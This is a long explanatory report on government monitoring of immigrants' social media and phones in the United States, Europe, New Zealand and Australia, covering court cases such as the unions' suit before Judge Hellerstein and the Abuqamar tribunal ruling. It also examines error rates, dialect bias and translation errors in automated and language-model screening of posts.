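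The plaintiffs challenge what they call the "Challenged Surveillance Program", which they say DHS and the State Department run together. They allege that the agencies search online for views the government dislikes, with the help of automated tools, and that senior officials publicly threaten people who express those views. As evidence of intent, the complaint cites officials' statements, including a July 2025 post in which the White House adviser Stephen Miller wrote that officials were working continuously to find foreigners who "espouse hatred for America or its people" and to revoke or deny their visas.

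The suit includes four First Amendment claims. The unions argue that the programme discriminates by viewpoint, that the threats amount to coercion, that the demand for account information violates rights to anonymity and association, and that other people lose the chance to hear what noncitizens would have said. Three more claims are under the Administrative Procedure Act. The unions want the court to stop the surveillance and order the agencies to purge the records it produced.

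The government replies that no such programme exists. Clayton and Jude describe the alleged programme as a compilation of public statements, media reports and a few enforcement actions, involving agencies that "use different technologies for different purposes". They also dispute several specific allegations, and on some of these their case is the stronger one.

The Associated Press reported that continuous vetting would include the social media accounts of all 55 million visa holders. Clayton and Jude tell the court that this was incorrect. They add that if the State Department had been vetting every visa holder's social media since August, it would hardly have needed to announce such vetting for H-1B applicants in December 2025. Their account fits the other evidence that the monitoring of all 55 million consists mostly of record checks.

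The lawyers also say that the three permanent residents whose cases appear in the complaint did not come to the government's attention through "any surveillance technology or screening program". They cite the findings from the academics' trial in Boston, where the evidence pointed to private lists and human analysts. This weakens the unions' point about automation but not their point about threats, since a student who deletes her posts may not care whether a program or Canary Mission would have found them.

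The government's account of the State Department's rules is less reassuring. Clayton and Jude stress that the cable of 25 March 2025 allowed consular officers to revoke a visa only on "particularized information" showing that a specific legal ground applied, not on suspicion. But that limit did not restrain Armstrong, the senior official in Washington. Four days before the cable, he had approved the revocation of Öztürk's visa after his own department found no such ground.

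The brief also describes a cable of 30 May 2025 on a pilot for applicants connected with Harvard University. Consular officers were to ask these applicants to make their accounts public, and to consider whether a private account or the lack of any online presence affected their credibility, so Ana could have come under suspicion even if she had posted nothing.

The government points out that the unions have not described any benefit that USCIS denied because of social media vetting. This matters because people who lose a green card have good reason to complain, and the unions had thousands of members to ask. But the August policy was seven months old when the government filed its brief, and applicants may not learn that an officer saw a post unless the officer mentions it.

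Clayton and Jude asked the judge to dismiss the case without deciding whether the alleged programme was constitutional, arguing that the court had no power to hear it. One argument was that immigration law sends disputes about deportation to the immigration courts and then to the courts of appeals, bars challenges to the decision to start a deportation case, and limits the injunctions a district court can issue. On this view, the unions' request to stop "adverse immigration consequences" would get around all of those rules.

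The government also argued that the unions lacked standing. The unions had submitted surveys of their members and descriptions of 23 anonymous people who said they had limited their speech or otherwise changed their behaviour. The government replied that none of them faced an imminent, credible threat, and that the lawsuit was not closely enough related to the unions' purposes. The unions also claimed losses of their own, including money spent on immigration advice and training, but the government argued that they had not shown the spending was involuntary or a real burden on their main work.

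Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the motion on 1 October 2026. He held that the unions had standing for themselves and on behalf of their members, and that the court had jurisdiction (closing lines of the order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers at EFF, called it their first major ruling in the case.

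The order lets the unions try to prove their allegations. It does not establish that the agencies run a single programme, that software selects people for their opinions, or that the USCIS policy is unlawful. Hellerstein told the government to answer the complaint by 16 October and set a conference for 21 October to plan the rest of the case. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on 14 November, showed no entry after his order. If the two sides go on to exchange evidence, the unions can ask for the search instructions, contracts and case records that would show which tools officers used and what they were looking for.

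## Programmes in Europe, New Zealand and Australia

American officials have disclosed little about how their software handles posts, but officials elsewhere have had to explain more because regulators, courts and freedom of information laws let outsiders demand answers. Most of the programmes disclosed are smaller than the American ones and have other purposes. EU agencies wanted to forecast migration, Germany wanted to identify asylum seekers who had no passport, and New Zealand was looking for boats. In Britain and Australia, ministers acted against individuals over their public statements.

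### The EU's asylum and border agencies

In 2017 the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), an EU agency that helps member states handle asylum claims, began monitoring what migrants wrote on social media. Staff searched public posts for keywords, often slang, in languages that migrants to Europe commonly speak. By June 2019 the languages included Arabic, Dari, Tigrinya, Hausa and French. Staff wrote regular reports on changing routes, smugglers' offers and discussion of asylum rules. They sent these reports to other EU bodies, authorities in 28 countries and four international organisations, including Interpol.

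EASO studied groups and intended its reports to contain no personal data, so a post was unlikely to count directly against its author. But the agency was interested in attitudes as well as routes. According to its record of the programme (EASO, 2019), the reports covered "changes in sentiment of targeted audiences", and those audiences included potential asylum seekers as well as smugglers.

EASO said that its staff looked at online groups "manually". They read the posts and translated them into English in their heads. A tool retrieved the posts first, but the agency's risk assessment did not name it, explain how it worked or give the number of posts it returned. The tool may only have matched keywords.

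In December 2018 EASO asked the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law on EU institutions, for advice on its social media monitoring. The EDPS responded with a temporary ban, which EASO dates to 30 September 2019, and posted its letter online in November 2019 (EDPS, *Social media monitoring reports*, 2019). Wiewiórowski (2019), in *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports*, found that no law gave the agency the power to do this work. EASO had relied on a provision about analysing the "sudden arrival of large numbers" of people, but the monitoring was permanent, and the provision concerned information that governments exchange with one another. Collecting information on smuggling and trafficking was also outside the agency's mandate.

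EASO's main defence was that its reports contained no personal data, but Wiewiórowski, then the assistant supervisor, found email addresses and a phone number in the sample EASO gave him. He also argued that removing names would not solve the problem. An analyst who reads many posts in Tigrinya may infer how Tigrinya speakers will react to a new border rule, and governments may then treat all of them accordingly. He called this a risk of "group discrimination", which individuals cannot avoid by controlling their own data.

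The agency also claimed that users could reasonably expect EU institutions to read their posts, given the EU's "narrative" on abuse of the asylum system. Wiewiórowski doubted that people outside Europe had heard this narrative. Many of them had posted to help others travel, but the agency was using the same information to help governments control travel. He warned of a possible chilling effect, though he had no evidence that anyone had posted less. In its risk assessment, EASO had simply answered "no" to the question of whether the monitoring could discourage people from exercising their rights.

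He did not conclude that such monitoring is always unlawful. Member states had shown keen interest in it, and he suggested that lawmakers explicitly authorise it, with safeguards, in the agency's next founding regulation. The ban therefore shows that an EU agency needs a clear legal basis before it collects posts in bulk, but not that the EU has rejected the practice.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, had a similar plan. It advertised for a supplier in 2016 in *Service contract for the provision of social media analysis and monitoring*. In 2019 it invited bids again, for a contract that Privacy International's *Coronavirus monitoring technologies were previously tested to monitor refugees* puts at €400,000. According to the tender text, *Service Contract for the Provision of Social Media Analysis Services*, the supplier would analyse social media to forecast irregular migration and help Frontex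 plan its operations. *#PrivacyWins*, from the campaign group Statewatch, republished a description of the plan as covering "migrants and civil society", which would have put European volunteers and charities under observation too.

Frontex cancelled the tender in November 2019. It told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) that new European border regulations had come into force and that it might modify the tender to fit them. *Beyond the Border*, from the Greek research institute EKKE, credits questions from journalists at Mediapart and legal objections from Privacy International and Statewatch. Privacy International itself points to the ban on EASO. These explanations are compatible, since EASO had just lost its programme for lack of a legal basis, which gave Frontex good reason to check its own. But no regulator or court ruled on the Frontex plan, and the agency remained free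 to return to it.

ETIAS, the EU's new travel authorisation, is the counterpart to the American ESTA. Once the system is running, Ana would need an authorisation to attend a conference in Lisbon. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), an official briefing from February, gives the last quarter of 2026 as the start date and explains that the system checks applications against EU databases. These hold records of visas, police and border alerts, entries and exits, and criminal convictions. As officials describe it, ETIAS compares records and does not read posts, so Ana's X account would matter only if it had already led to an alert or a conviction.

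### Germany's phone reports

On 15 May 2019 an Afghan woman applied for asylum at Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF). She had no valid passport, but she had given the authorities an Afghan identity document, a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens. Officials still told her to unlock her phone and connected it to a special computer. In less than an hour, software had copied the data and produced a report listing the countries she exchanged the most calls and messages with, the languages she used, and the countries where her contacts were.

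This procedure is on record because she sued. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), Germany's highest court for such disputes, ruled on the final appeal in *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023). The software did not assess her opinions, and by law BAMF could use the report only to establish her identity and nationality. The report could easily be misleading even for that purpose. She had lived in Iran for about ten years before coming to Europe, so frequent calls to Iran would have been weak evidence of whether she was Afghan.

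Before the report could enter the asylum file, a BAMF staff lawyer had to decide whether using it was necessary and proportionate. But that review took place on 28 May, almost two weeks after the software had processed the phone. BAMF argued that this sequence was lawful because copying the data was not yet "analysing" it, and that a stricter rule would slow down establishing identities.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed, holding that analysis begins when officials copy the phone, so the legal conditions must already be met when they ask for the PIN. One condition is that no milder means would achieve the same purpose. BAMF had three documents it had not yet assessed, could compare her details with official registers, and could ask the interpreter whether anything about her speech seemed odd. The interpreter had noticed nothing unusual. The court added that BAMF did not appear to have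 used the phone report to settle any doubt about her identity.

Older figures suggest that this was typical. According to government answers quoted by members of the Bundestag, the readings disproved the stated identity in 2 percent of cases, confirmed it in 34 percent and yielded nothing usable in 64 percent. The members calculated a cost of at least €10,000 for each deception found. Confirmations have some value, particularly for applicants with no papers, but BAMF might have obtained many of them by looking at documents or asking questions.

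The practice continued after the ruling. BAMF's *Auslesen mobiler Datenträger* (2024), an internal instruction dated a year later, still requires applicants without a passport or other suitable proof of identity to hand over their devices and the data needed to access them on request. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties group, was still pursuing a complaint with the federal data protection commissioner in June 2025. It argues that the law is too vague about which data officials may collect and on what grounds.

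Austria and Switzerland have similar laws. Since September 2018, Austrian authorities have been able to analyse asylum seekers' devices when the available evidence does not establish their identity or route, according to the legal database JUSLINE. The Swiss provision, published on the government platform Fedlex, also covers data in the cloud. It requires the migration authority to assess necessity and proportionality in each case beforehand, whereas BAMF had made that assessment too late.

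### Three statements in Manchester

Dana Abuqamar, a Jordanian-Canadian of Palestinian origin, was a 19-year-old law student at the University of Manchester and president of the student society Manchester Friends of Palestine. On the afternoon of 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, she wrote a post for the society's Facebook and Instagram pages calling for a demonstration in support of "the Palestinian Resistance". The next day she told the crowd that Gaza "was actively resisting", and then said in a Sky News interview that Palestinians were "full of pride" and "full of joy" at what had happened.

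The First-tier Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons* (2024) describes how these statements reached the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The case began with enquiries made on behalf of the immigration minister, Robert Jenrick. *Supporting Palestinians' Right to Resistance is protected under Free Speech* (2024), by the European Legal Support Center, which supported the student, quotes court documents in which Jenrick asked whether it would be "possible to revoke her student visa". She had spoken on national television, so finding her did not require software.

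On 13 October the Home Office asked three specialist units for assessments, which it received a week later. One thought it "almost certain" that she had made statements in support of Hamas. Another, which follows extremist communications, found that the interview had not featured in recent extremist discussions online and that other events had probably overtaken it. The third, which deals with community tensions, stressed the distinction between supporting Palestinians and supporting Hamas, and thought she might have misspoken. On 1 December the Home Office cancelled her permission to be in the country on the ground that her presence was "not conducive to the public good".

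Abuqamar appealed on human rights grounds, and two judges heard evidence over two days in September 2024. The government had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that her presence harmed the public good. Its lawyer, who did not call her an extremist, argued that she must have known by then that Hamas had killed civilians, and that her words expressed support for it whatever she had intended.

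On the first point, the government had good evidence. British media had reported a Hamas assault from 7.20 that morning, and some of the social media sources she cited had mentioned attacks on civilians. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that this tended to undermine her account, but believed her after hearing her under cross-examination. It found that she had been absorbed by images of people breaking through the Gaza fence, had spent most of the day on a trip with her visiting mother, and had been naïve and "probably reckless". Within days, she had said publicly that she did not condone the killing of civilians.

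On the second point, the judges asked how an informed and reasonable observer would understand the statements. None of the statements endorsed Hamas by name or mentioned attacks on civilians, and the observer would know that people also use phrases such as "actively resisting" for lawful acts. The judges added that she should have won even if her words amounted to support for Hamas. She had not repeated the statements, the police had not investigated her, and there was little sign of harm to the public. Removing her would therefore breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression.

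Jewish organisations criticised the ruling. The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestinian student who had visa revoked* quotes Jonathan Turner of UK Lawyers for Israel as saying that many people who heard her remarks on 8 October "would have understood them as glorifying the atrocities". That is a reasonable objection to the tribunal's imagined observer, who knew much more than most viewers of a short television interview. It has less force against the judges' fallback finding that, even on the worst reading of her remarks, they did too little harm to justify removal.

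The decision came after she had graduated with first-class honours and only fifteen days before her original permission was due to expire, on 30 October 2024.

### Cobwebs and false profiles in New Zealand

In March 2020 New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which runs the immigration service, signed a contract for search tools from Cobwebs, the Israeli company behind Tangles. The ministry's business case called for tools that could search text, images, audio and video, as well as WhatsApp, without the people concerned knowing. The results could include a person's political and religious views, according to *MBIE ends contract with spyware company* (2024) by RNZ, the national public broadcaster.

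MBIE described a much narrower use than the tools allowed. It said it used them only to prevent or detect a "mass arrival" of asylum seekers by boat, which New Zealand has never experienced, and that it looked only at open sources. By this account, it did not use Cobwebs to vet visa applicants.

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) hardly used Cobwebs. In a letter to an RNZ journalist, MBIE (2023) said that it took the tools offline in December 2020 while it wrote safeguards. It restored them in May 2021, but staff did not use them until April 2022, because the pandemic had reduced both the risk of boats arriving and the number of analysts available to look for them. The ministry paid for licences throughout. RNZ counted about six successful uses in 2022–23.

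In July 2021 New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) refused to release any part of the programme's business case or privacy assessment. The journalist who had requested them complained to the Ombudsman, who reviews such refusals, and in October 2022 the ministry released redacted copies. MBIE (2022) argued in its covering letter that full disclosure would help the groups it was watching, who might change their behaviour or plant false information. That is a sensible reason to withhold search terms but a poor one to withhold the programme's purpose, which the ministry had also blacked out and later restored.

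RNZ's *Immigration minister questioned over knowledge of Cobwebs use* reported that officials had not consulted the Privacy Commissioner before they began. The inspector-general who audits the country's spy agencies had no authority over the ministry. Facebook had banned Cobwebs in 2021, and its parent company said Cobwebs customers had used accounts to trick people into revealing personal information and letting them into closed groups. MBIE let the contract lapse in April 2024 and would not say why. No regulator or court had ordered it to stop, and it was already looking for a replacement.

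MBIE staff are also allowed to look into people online using false personas (invented profiles), a lower-tech method that probably affected many more people. MBIE (2024) says that most temporary visitors need no risk review, but that staff may use a false persona when reviewing those who do. RNZ (2024) reported that staff had used false personas 538 times in immigration work and 633 times in refugee work since 2021, and that the ministry had not audited the practice in that time. The ministry that handles welfare benefits banned the technique in 2024, after a review said it appeared "deceptive and underhanded".

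A false persona can also give officials access to posts that are not public, although most governments claim to read only what people have chosen to make public. If Ana accepted an official as a friend, the official could read everything she shares with friends. The figures do not show how often staff befriended people this way, or how many of the 1,171 uses affected a decision.

### Candace Owens and the risk of discord

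The American commentator Candace Owens, whose legal name is Candace Owens Farmer, applied in September 2024 for an Australian visa for a speaking tour. The Minister for Home Affairs refused it on 25 October. Under Australia's Migration Act, the minister may refuse a visa if he reasonably suspects that the applicant fails a "character test" and thinks refusal is in the national interest. Applicants can fail the test if there is a risk that they would incite "discord in the Australian community or in a segment of that community".

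According to the High Court of Australia's *Farmer v Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), the minister considered Owens's comments under headings such as "Holocaust denial", "Islamophobia" and "COVID-19 and anti-vaccination", and noted that YouTube had suspended her in 2023. He cited warnings from the domestic intelligence agency that inflamed language could raise tensions, and an academic's view that hate speech can lead to violence. He accepted that she had not promoted direct violence and had promised to obey her visa conditions.

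Australians could already watch her online, where she had more than 18 million followers worldwide. The minister answered that her presence would attract media coverage and could "galvanise discord" at a tense moment. This was the weakest part of his reasoning, because he offered general evidence about extremism but little about how much a visit would add to the reach she already had. But the law requires only a risk of discord, so the minister does not have to prove that it would follow.

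Owens did not get a hearing like Abuqamar's. The minister makes such decisions personally, and the Act excludes the rules of natural justice, which would normally entitle a person to respond before a decision. She could ask him to reconsider afterwards and did so, but he had still not answered when her case went to the High Court in March 2025.

Owens argued in that court that the provision violated Australia's implied freedom of political communication, which judges derive from the constitution's system of elected government. This freedom limits what laws parliament may pass, but it is not a personal right, so a speaker cannot rely on it as an American relies on the First Amendment. She also argued that "discord" could mean mere disagreement, in which case almost any political speaker might fail the test.

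All seven judges of the High Court of Australia ruled against Candace Owens Farmer on 15 October 2025, but they narrowed the provision. According to the court's summary, *Candace Owens Farmer v Minister for Home Affairs & Anor* (2025), it applies only to a person who poses a risk of stirring up dissension or strife "of a kind or to a degree that is harmful". A majority accepted that even this version burdens political communication, but found the burden justified. The court held that the minister had not misread the law, because he had found a risk of physical or psychological harm. The judges were not asked whether he was right about that risk.

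Three months later parliament gave the minister wider powers through the *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Act 2026*, which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as in force, with a text dated 21 January 2026. The Attorney-General's Department says that the minister can now refuse or cancel a visa for "hate‑motivated conduct" or for offences that involve spreading hatred or extremism. According to the Executive Council of Australian Jewry's explainer on the Act, the minister can also refuse a visa over conduct that an applicant is only "likely to engage in".

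The speed of the change drew criticism. The Australian Human Rights Commission called the consultation inadequate in *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism Bill 2026* (2026), which it submitted to a parliamentary committee on 15 January, six days before the date on the Act. The submission dealt with the new character grounds separately from the lower threshold for the old ones. For most applicants, past posts are the best evidence of what they are likely to say, so the new ground gives officials a reason to read them. The published descriptions of the Act do not mention any programme for doing so.

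### Bulk collection and the reported individual

EASO and BAMF collected data on people because of their language or their missing passports, whereas Abuqamar and Owens drew officials' attention because of what they had said.

A bulk programme treats people more evenly at the start. Every applicant without papers could expect BAMF to ask for a phone, whatever their politics. When ministers act on individual cases, someone has to notice the person first, so prominent people and those with organised opponents are more likely to be singled out. Another student in the Manchester crowd could have said the same things as Abuqamar and kept her visa because Sky News did not interview her. Canary Mission's list similarly drew attention to particular people in the United States.

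But bulk collection leaves little time to interpret each post. The British government used three specialist units and wrote a 20-page decision to judge three short statements. Two judges then spent two days on the evidence and still reached the opposite conclusion from the Home Office. No agency could give that much attention to even a small fraction of the 3.5 million responses that USCIS expects each year, so a borderline post in a bulk system will usually get a keyword match or a quick look.

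The programmes also differ in whether the people affected find out about them. Abuqamar received a letter giving reasons and could contest them. Most of the Tigrinya speakers whose posts EASO read did not know the agency existed, so they could not have complained. A regulator with the power to stop the whole programme protected them better than any individual appeal could have. New Zealand also had a privacy commissioner, but officials consulted that office only after they had bought and used the software.

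The risk to speech is greatest when a government both collects social media accounts in bulk and can punish the opinions it finds there. None of the European or New Zealand programmes is known to have combined the two. Australia can refuse people for their views but has no documented bulk collection, while the United States now has both. The German ruling suggests one way to keep them separate, because it requires officials to have a reason specific to the applicant before they run the software.

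## How often automated screening of posts is wrong, and about whom

One problem with ICE's 2017 plan was low precision, meaning that most flags are wrong, and any program that screens millions of people for something rare would have the same problem. Suppose a government screens 55 million people, the number of visa holders the State Department claims to keep under review, and 5,500 of them (1 in 10,000) belong to the category it is looking for. Suppose also that a hypothetical tool catches 95 percent of those 5,500 people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

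The tool finds 5,225 of the people sought and misses 275. It also flags about 550,000 others, so its precision is about 0.9 percent.

The same tool is 99 percent accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99.99 percent accurate, so a vendor's accuracy figure is almost useless here. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged, to about 55,000, but still only about 9 percent of flags would be correct. For most flags to be correct, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 1 person in 10,500.

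A government can also raise precision by widening the category. If it counts 1 person in 100 as having a "hostile attitude", the original tool's precision rises to about 49 percent. This happens because many more people now fit the category, not because the software has improved.

These figures count each person once, but classifiers usually judge individual posts, and people write many of them. Suppose Ana, the Brazilian doctoral student, has written 1,000 harmless posts in five years, and a program wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000. If its mistakes are independent, she has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice mistakes cluster, because a program that misreads one of her jokes will probably misread similar ones. Still, people who post often are more likely to be wrongly flagged than people who rarely post.

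### What human review adds and what it costs

Agencies usually respond to this arithmetic by pointing out that an officer checks the flags. That check can make a big difference, for example if officers clear 95 percent of the people the tool wrongly flagged and uphold the flags on 95 percent of those it rightly flagged.

| False positive rate of the tool | People wrongly flagged | Precision before review | Wrongly flagged people left after review | Precision after review |
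|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 550,000 | 0.9% | 27,500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 55,000 | 9% | 2,750 | 64% |

With the weaker tool, careful review still leaves more than five innocent people flagged for each person sought. The officers also wrongly clear about 260 of the people sought, and they cannot find the 275 whom the tool missed, because they never receive those files.

Checking all 555,000 flagged people would cost about $27 million at $48.70 per case, the staffing cost in the 2016 refugee pilots. It would require 44 times as many checks as USCIS reported for 2025. The better tool would reduce the cost to about $3 million. Faster review would also cost less, but if officers cleared only half of the mistaken flags, fewer than 2 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

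The table also assumes that officers' mistakes are independent of the tool's. That is optimistic, because officers may rely on the flag itself or on the same bad translation the tool used.

### From test sets to a day of real posts

The closest public evidence on real error rates comes from research on hate speech. Hate speech differs from support for terrorism or "anti-American" views, but it is similarly rare and political and depends just as much on context.

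Researchers have long tested classifiers on collections that contain far more hate than ordinary social media does. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this inflates the classifiers' scores. They took random tweets from 21 September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. They then compared the classifiers' average precision, which summarises what share of flagged posts are hateful as the threshold for flagging is lowered to catch more hate. Average precision was 87 percent on a set of purpose-built test sentences, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9 percent on the random tweets.

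*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added GPT-5.1, a large language model from late 2025. About 0.29 percent of the tweets were hateful. GPT-5.1 could catch a large share of them only at very low precision, and no setting of the older classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall (the share of real cases that a program catches). Many false positives were tweets that contained swearing or insults but did not attack a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to report or criticise it.

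Performance varied widely by language. The best of the older classifiers had an average precision of 31 percent in French, 21 percent in Portuguese, 11 percent in English, 8 percent in Arabic and 2 percent in Turkish. More training data did not guarantee a better result, since English has the most but scored below French and Portuguese.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score, so a reader who started at the top would find hate far faster than one who read at random. These figures imply that even in that top group, only about one tweet in 20 would be hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that Twitter would need about 26,700 moderators to see 80 percent of the hateful tweets in all eight languages, if three moderators read each tweet and each moderator read 100 tweets an hour. With one reader per tweet, it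 would need about 8,900.

This is a reasonable argument for using software to sort posts for people to read, but a poor one for treating a flag as a finding. Moreover, Twitter could tolerate some wrong removals because a user who loses one tweet can write another.

A much smaller test shows that a high accuracy figure can mislead when few posts are hateful. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), researchers tested the older model GPT-4o on 133 posts that they had labelled by hand. It was 97.7 percent accurate, but only three of the posts were hateful. GPT-4o missed two of them and wrongly flagged a satire of Islamophobic reasoning, so a program that flagged nothing would have been equally accurate.

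### The 2019 studies of African American English

Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and vocabulary.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. They used another program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One classifier wrongly flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English more typical of white users. The other wrongly flagged 26 percent of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of those in English more typical of white users.

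The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94 percent) than on white-aligned English (88 percent). This is probably because the workers had labelled most of the African American English tweets in that collection offensive, so a program that flagged them freely usually agreed with their labels. An agency that compared only accuracy between groups would have concluded that the tool favoured Black users.

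The bias began with the people who labelled the data. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked workers to rate the same 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Workers who saw only the text judged 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English to be potentially offensive to someone. The figure was 33 percent among workers who also saw the likely dialect, and 30 percent among those asked to consider the author's likely race.

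Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in five datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each and ran it on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled African American English and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. One classifier labelled 4.9 percent of the first group's tweets as hate speech, against 1.9 percent of the second's. Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the gap could partly reflect real differences in what people wrote. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same offensive word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

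Developers have since found ways to reduce this bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to ignore signs of dialect, which substantially reduced its false positives on African American English with little loss in overall performance. But older tools are still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular open toxicity model and found that it rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Large language models also still show some preference for standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open models tended to continue a passage of African American English in standard English, although the experiment did not test whether they would flag such a passage.

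Few visa applicants write African American English, but the same errors could affect Nigerian or Indian English if the people who label the training data do not speak it. In the *HateDay* tests on tweets from Nigeria, a classifier built for that country had an average precision of 31 percent, compared with 9 percent for Perspective, a widely used tool from a Google sister company. The comparison favored the Nigerian classifier because its developers had used a definition of hate speech similar to the one in the tests.

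### Wrong accounts and wrong translations

Matching accounts to the right person was already a problem in the US pilots of 2015 to 2017. Wrong matches are probably most likely for people with common names and people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, such as Mohammed. Better software can compare more clues, and applicants can confirm which accounts are theirs. But a program that matches more accounts can make more wrong matches in total, especially when it looks for accounts that the applicant did not list.

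Translation is another source of error. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five language models to classify Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and classified its own translation. The label changed for 16 to 18 percent of posts with three leading models from 2024 and 2025, and for 27 and 32 percent with two small open models.

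In 2 to 10 percent of cases, depending on the model, the post was labeled normal in Urdu but harmful in English translation. Kara-Isitt and colleagues treat these as harmful posts that the model missed in the original. For an applicant, the worry is that translation made a harmless post look harmful. The experiment cannot show which happened, because it compared each model's labels with each other, not with verified labels. The choice of translator also affected the results. On a sample of 125 posts, the three leading models changed 12 to 15 percent of their labels when Google Translate supplied the English, and 19 to 25 percent when a weaker open translation system did.

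Newer models have narrowed the gap between languages. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) rated models by F1, which combines precision and recall into a single score of at most 1. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 0.87 in English and 0.75 in Urdu. Qwen 2.5, a newer Chinese model, scored 0.81 in Urdu, which is half as far below GPT-3.5's English score.

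Accuracy in Arabic is harder to summarise because the spoken varieties differ so much from one another and from the formal written language. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 safe and unsafe requests that people might type to a chatbot. The researchers trained a model on these requests, and it scored about 0.95 or higher in formal Arabic and four dialects but 0.85 in Moroccan. Four small language models given only a few examples scored 0.70 to 0.74 overall.

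The dialect a model handles worst can change with the model or the task. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and asked three native speakers of each dialect whether the comments were sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model released in 2026, did best on the Moroccan comments and worst on the Egyptian ones. Although it had seen only eight examples, it slightly outscored smaller models that the researchers had trained on about 1,500 comments per dialect. It also clearly beat four language models built for Arabic. An agency could therefore no longer assume that a general model will do badly on dialect, but nor could it assume that a good result in one dialect will carry over to another.

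None of these tests covers Persian or Pashto, the main languages of Iran and Afghanistan. The results in Arabic and Urdu only weakly indicate how well screening would work in either. Even within Europe, performance drops in smaller languages. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), both a version of Anthropic's Claude and a model adapted for Greek flagged harmless texts more often in Greek than in English or French.

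### Misreading the context

A program may have the right account and a good translation and still mistake quotation or irony for endorsement.

Classifiers often misjudge posts because they learn from words that appear in harmful training examples. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a survey of this research, words for groups of people can become false signals of toxicity if they appear too often in abusive training posts. In the same way, if a vetting tool's examples of support for terrorism all mention Gaza, it may flag a student who asks for donations to a hospital there.

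Large language models handle this better than older classifiers, and recent ones have improved further. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) tested how well a range of models identified antisemitic posts. Seeing the account name, which might reveal that a post came from a news outlet or a campaign group, affected how earlier models performed. It no longer affected the newest versions of Gemma and Qwen, two families of open models, which seemed able to tell from the text alone whether a post was neutral reporting or critical comment. The best model had an F1 score of 0.83 and was 88 percent accurate.

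An error rate of one in eight is impressive for a subtle task, but it is high when the answer goes into someone's immigration file. The answers counted as correct also came from a single expert, a master's student in antisemitism research, so the score measures how often a model agreed with one person.

Better models can also make new kinds of mistakes. In the Arabic test, GPT-5.6 Terra missed few of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, but it flagged about a fifth of those that all three considered harmless, even when it was given the annotators' own definition. The rate on ordinary posts would be lower, because these comments came from videos on subjects such as marriage and harassment, and the researchers had picked out many that looked sexist. Still, a fifth is far above the 1 percent in the illustrative example.

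Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 harmless comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged and the smaller Arabic models did not. The largest group, 35 comments, gave religious advice about modesty. One Egyptian comment told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators labelled it not sexist. Another 22 comments were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law.

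These results suggest that a general model may treat ordinary religious speech as objectionable where people from the same society do not. The smaller models avoided this error because they were trained on labels from local annotators, though they missed more of the subtle sexism. Immigration officers are not searching for sexism, but a tool looking for hostility to American "culture" could make a similar error.

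Some misreadings come from missing context rather than from the model. When all the systems missed a sexist comment, it was often because its meaning depended on the video or on earlier comments, which the systems did not have. An agency can fix that by collecting the whole thread, but it then collects other people's posts too.

### When annotators disagree about the label

There is usually a right answer to who owns an account, what the words in a post mean and whether the writer was joking. Someone could find it by asking the applicant, consulting a good translator or reading the rest of the conversation. Developers can therefore build reliable test sets for these questions, see where a model fails and improve it. This is harder for judgments about whether a post is hateful, extremist or "anti-American", because they often have no right answer to test against.

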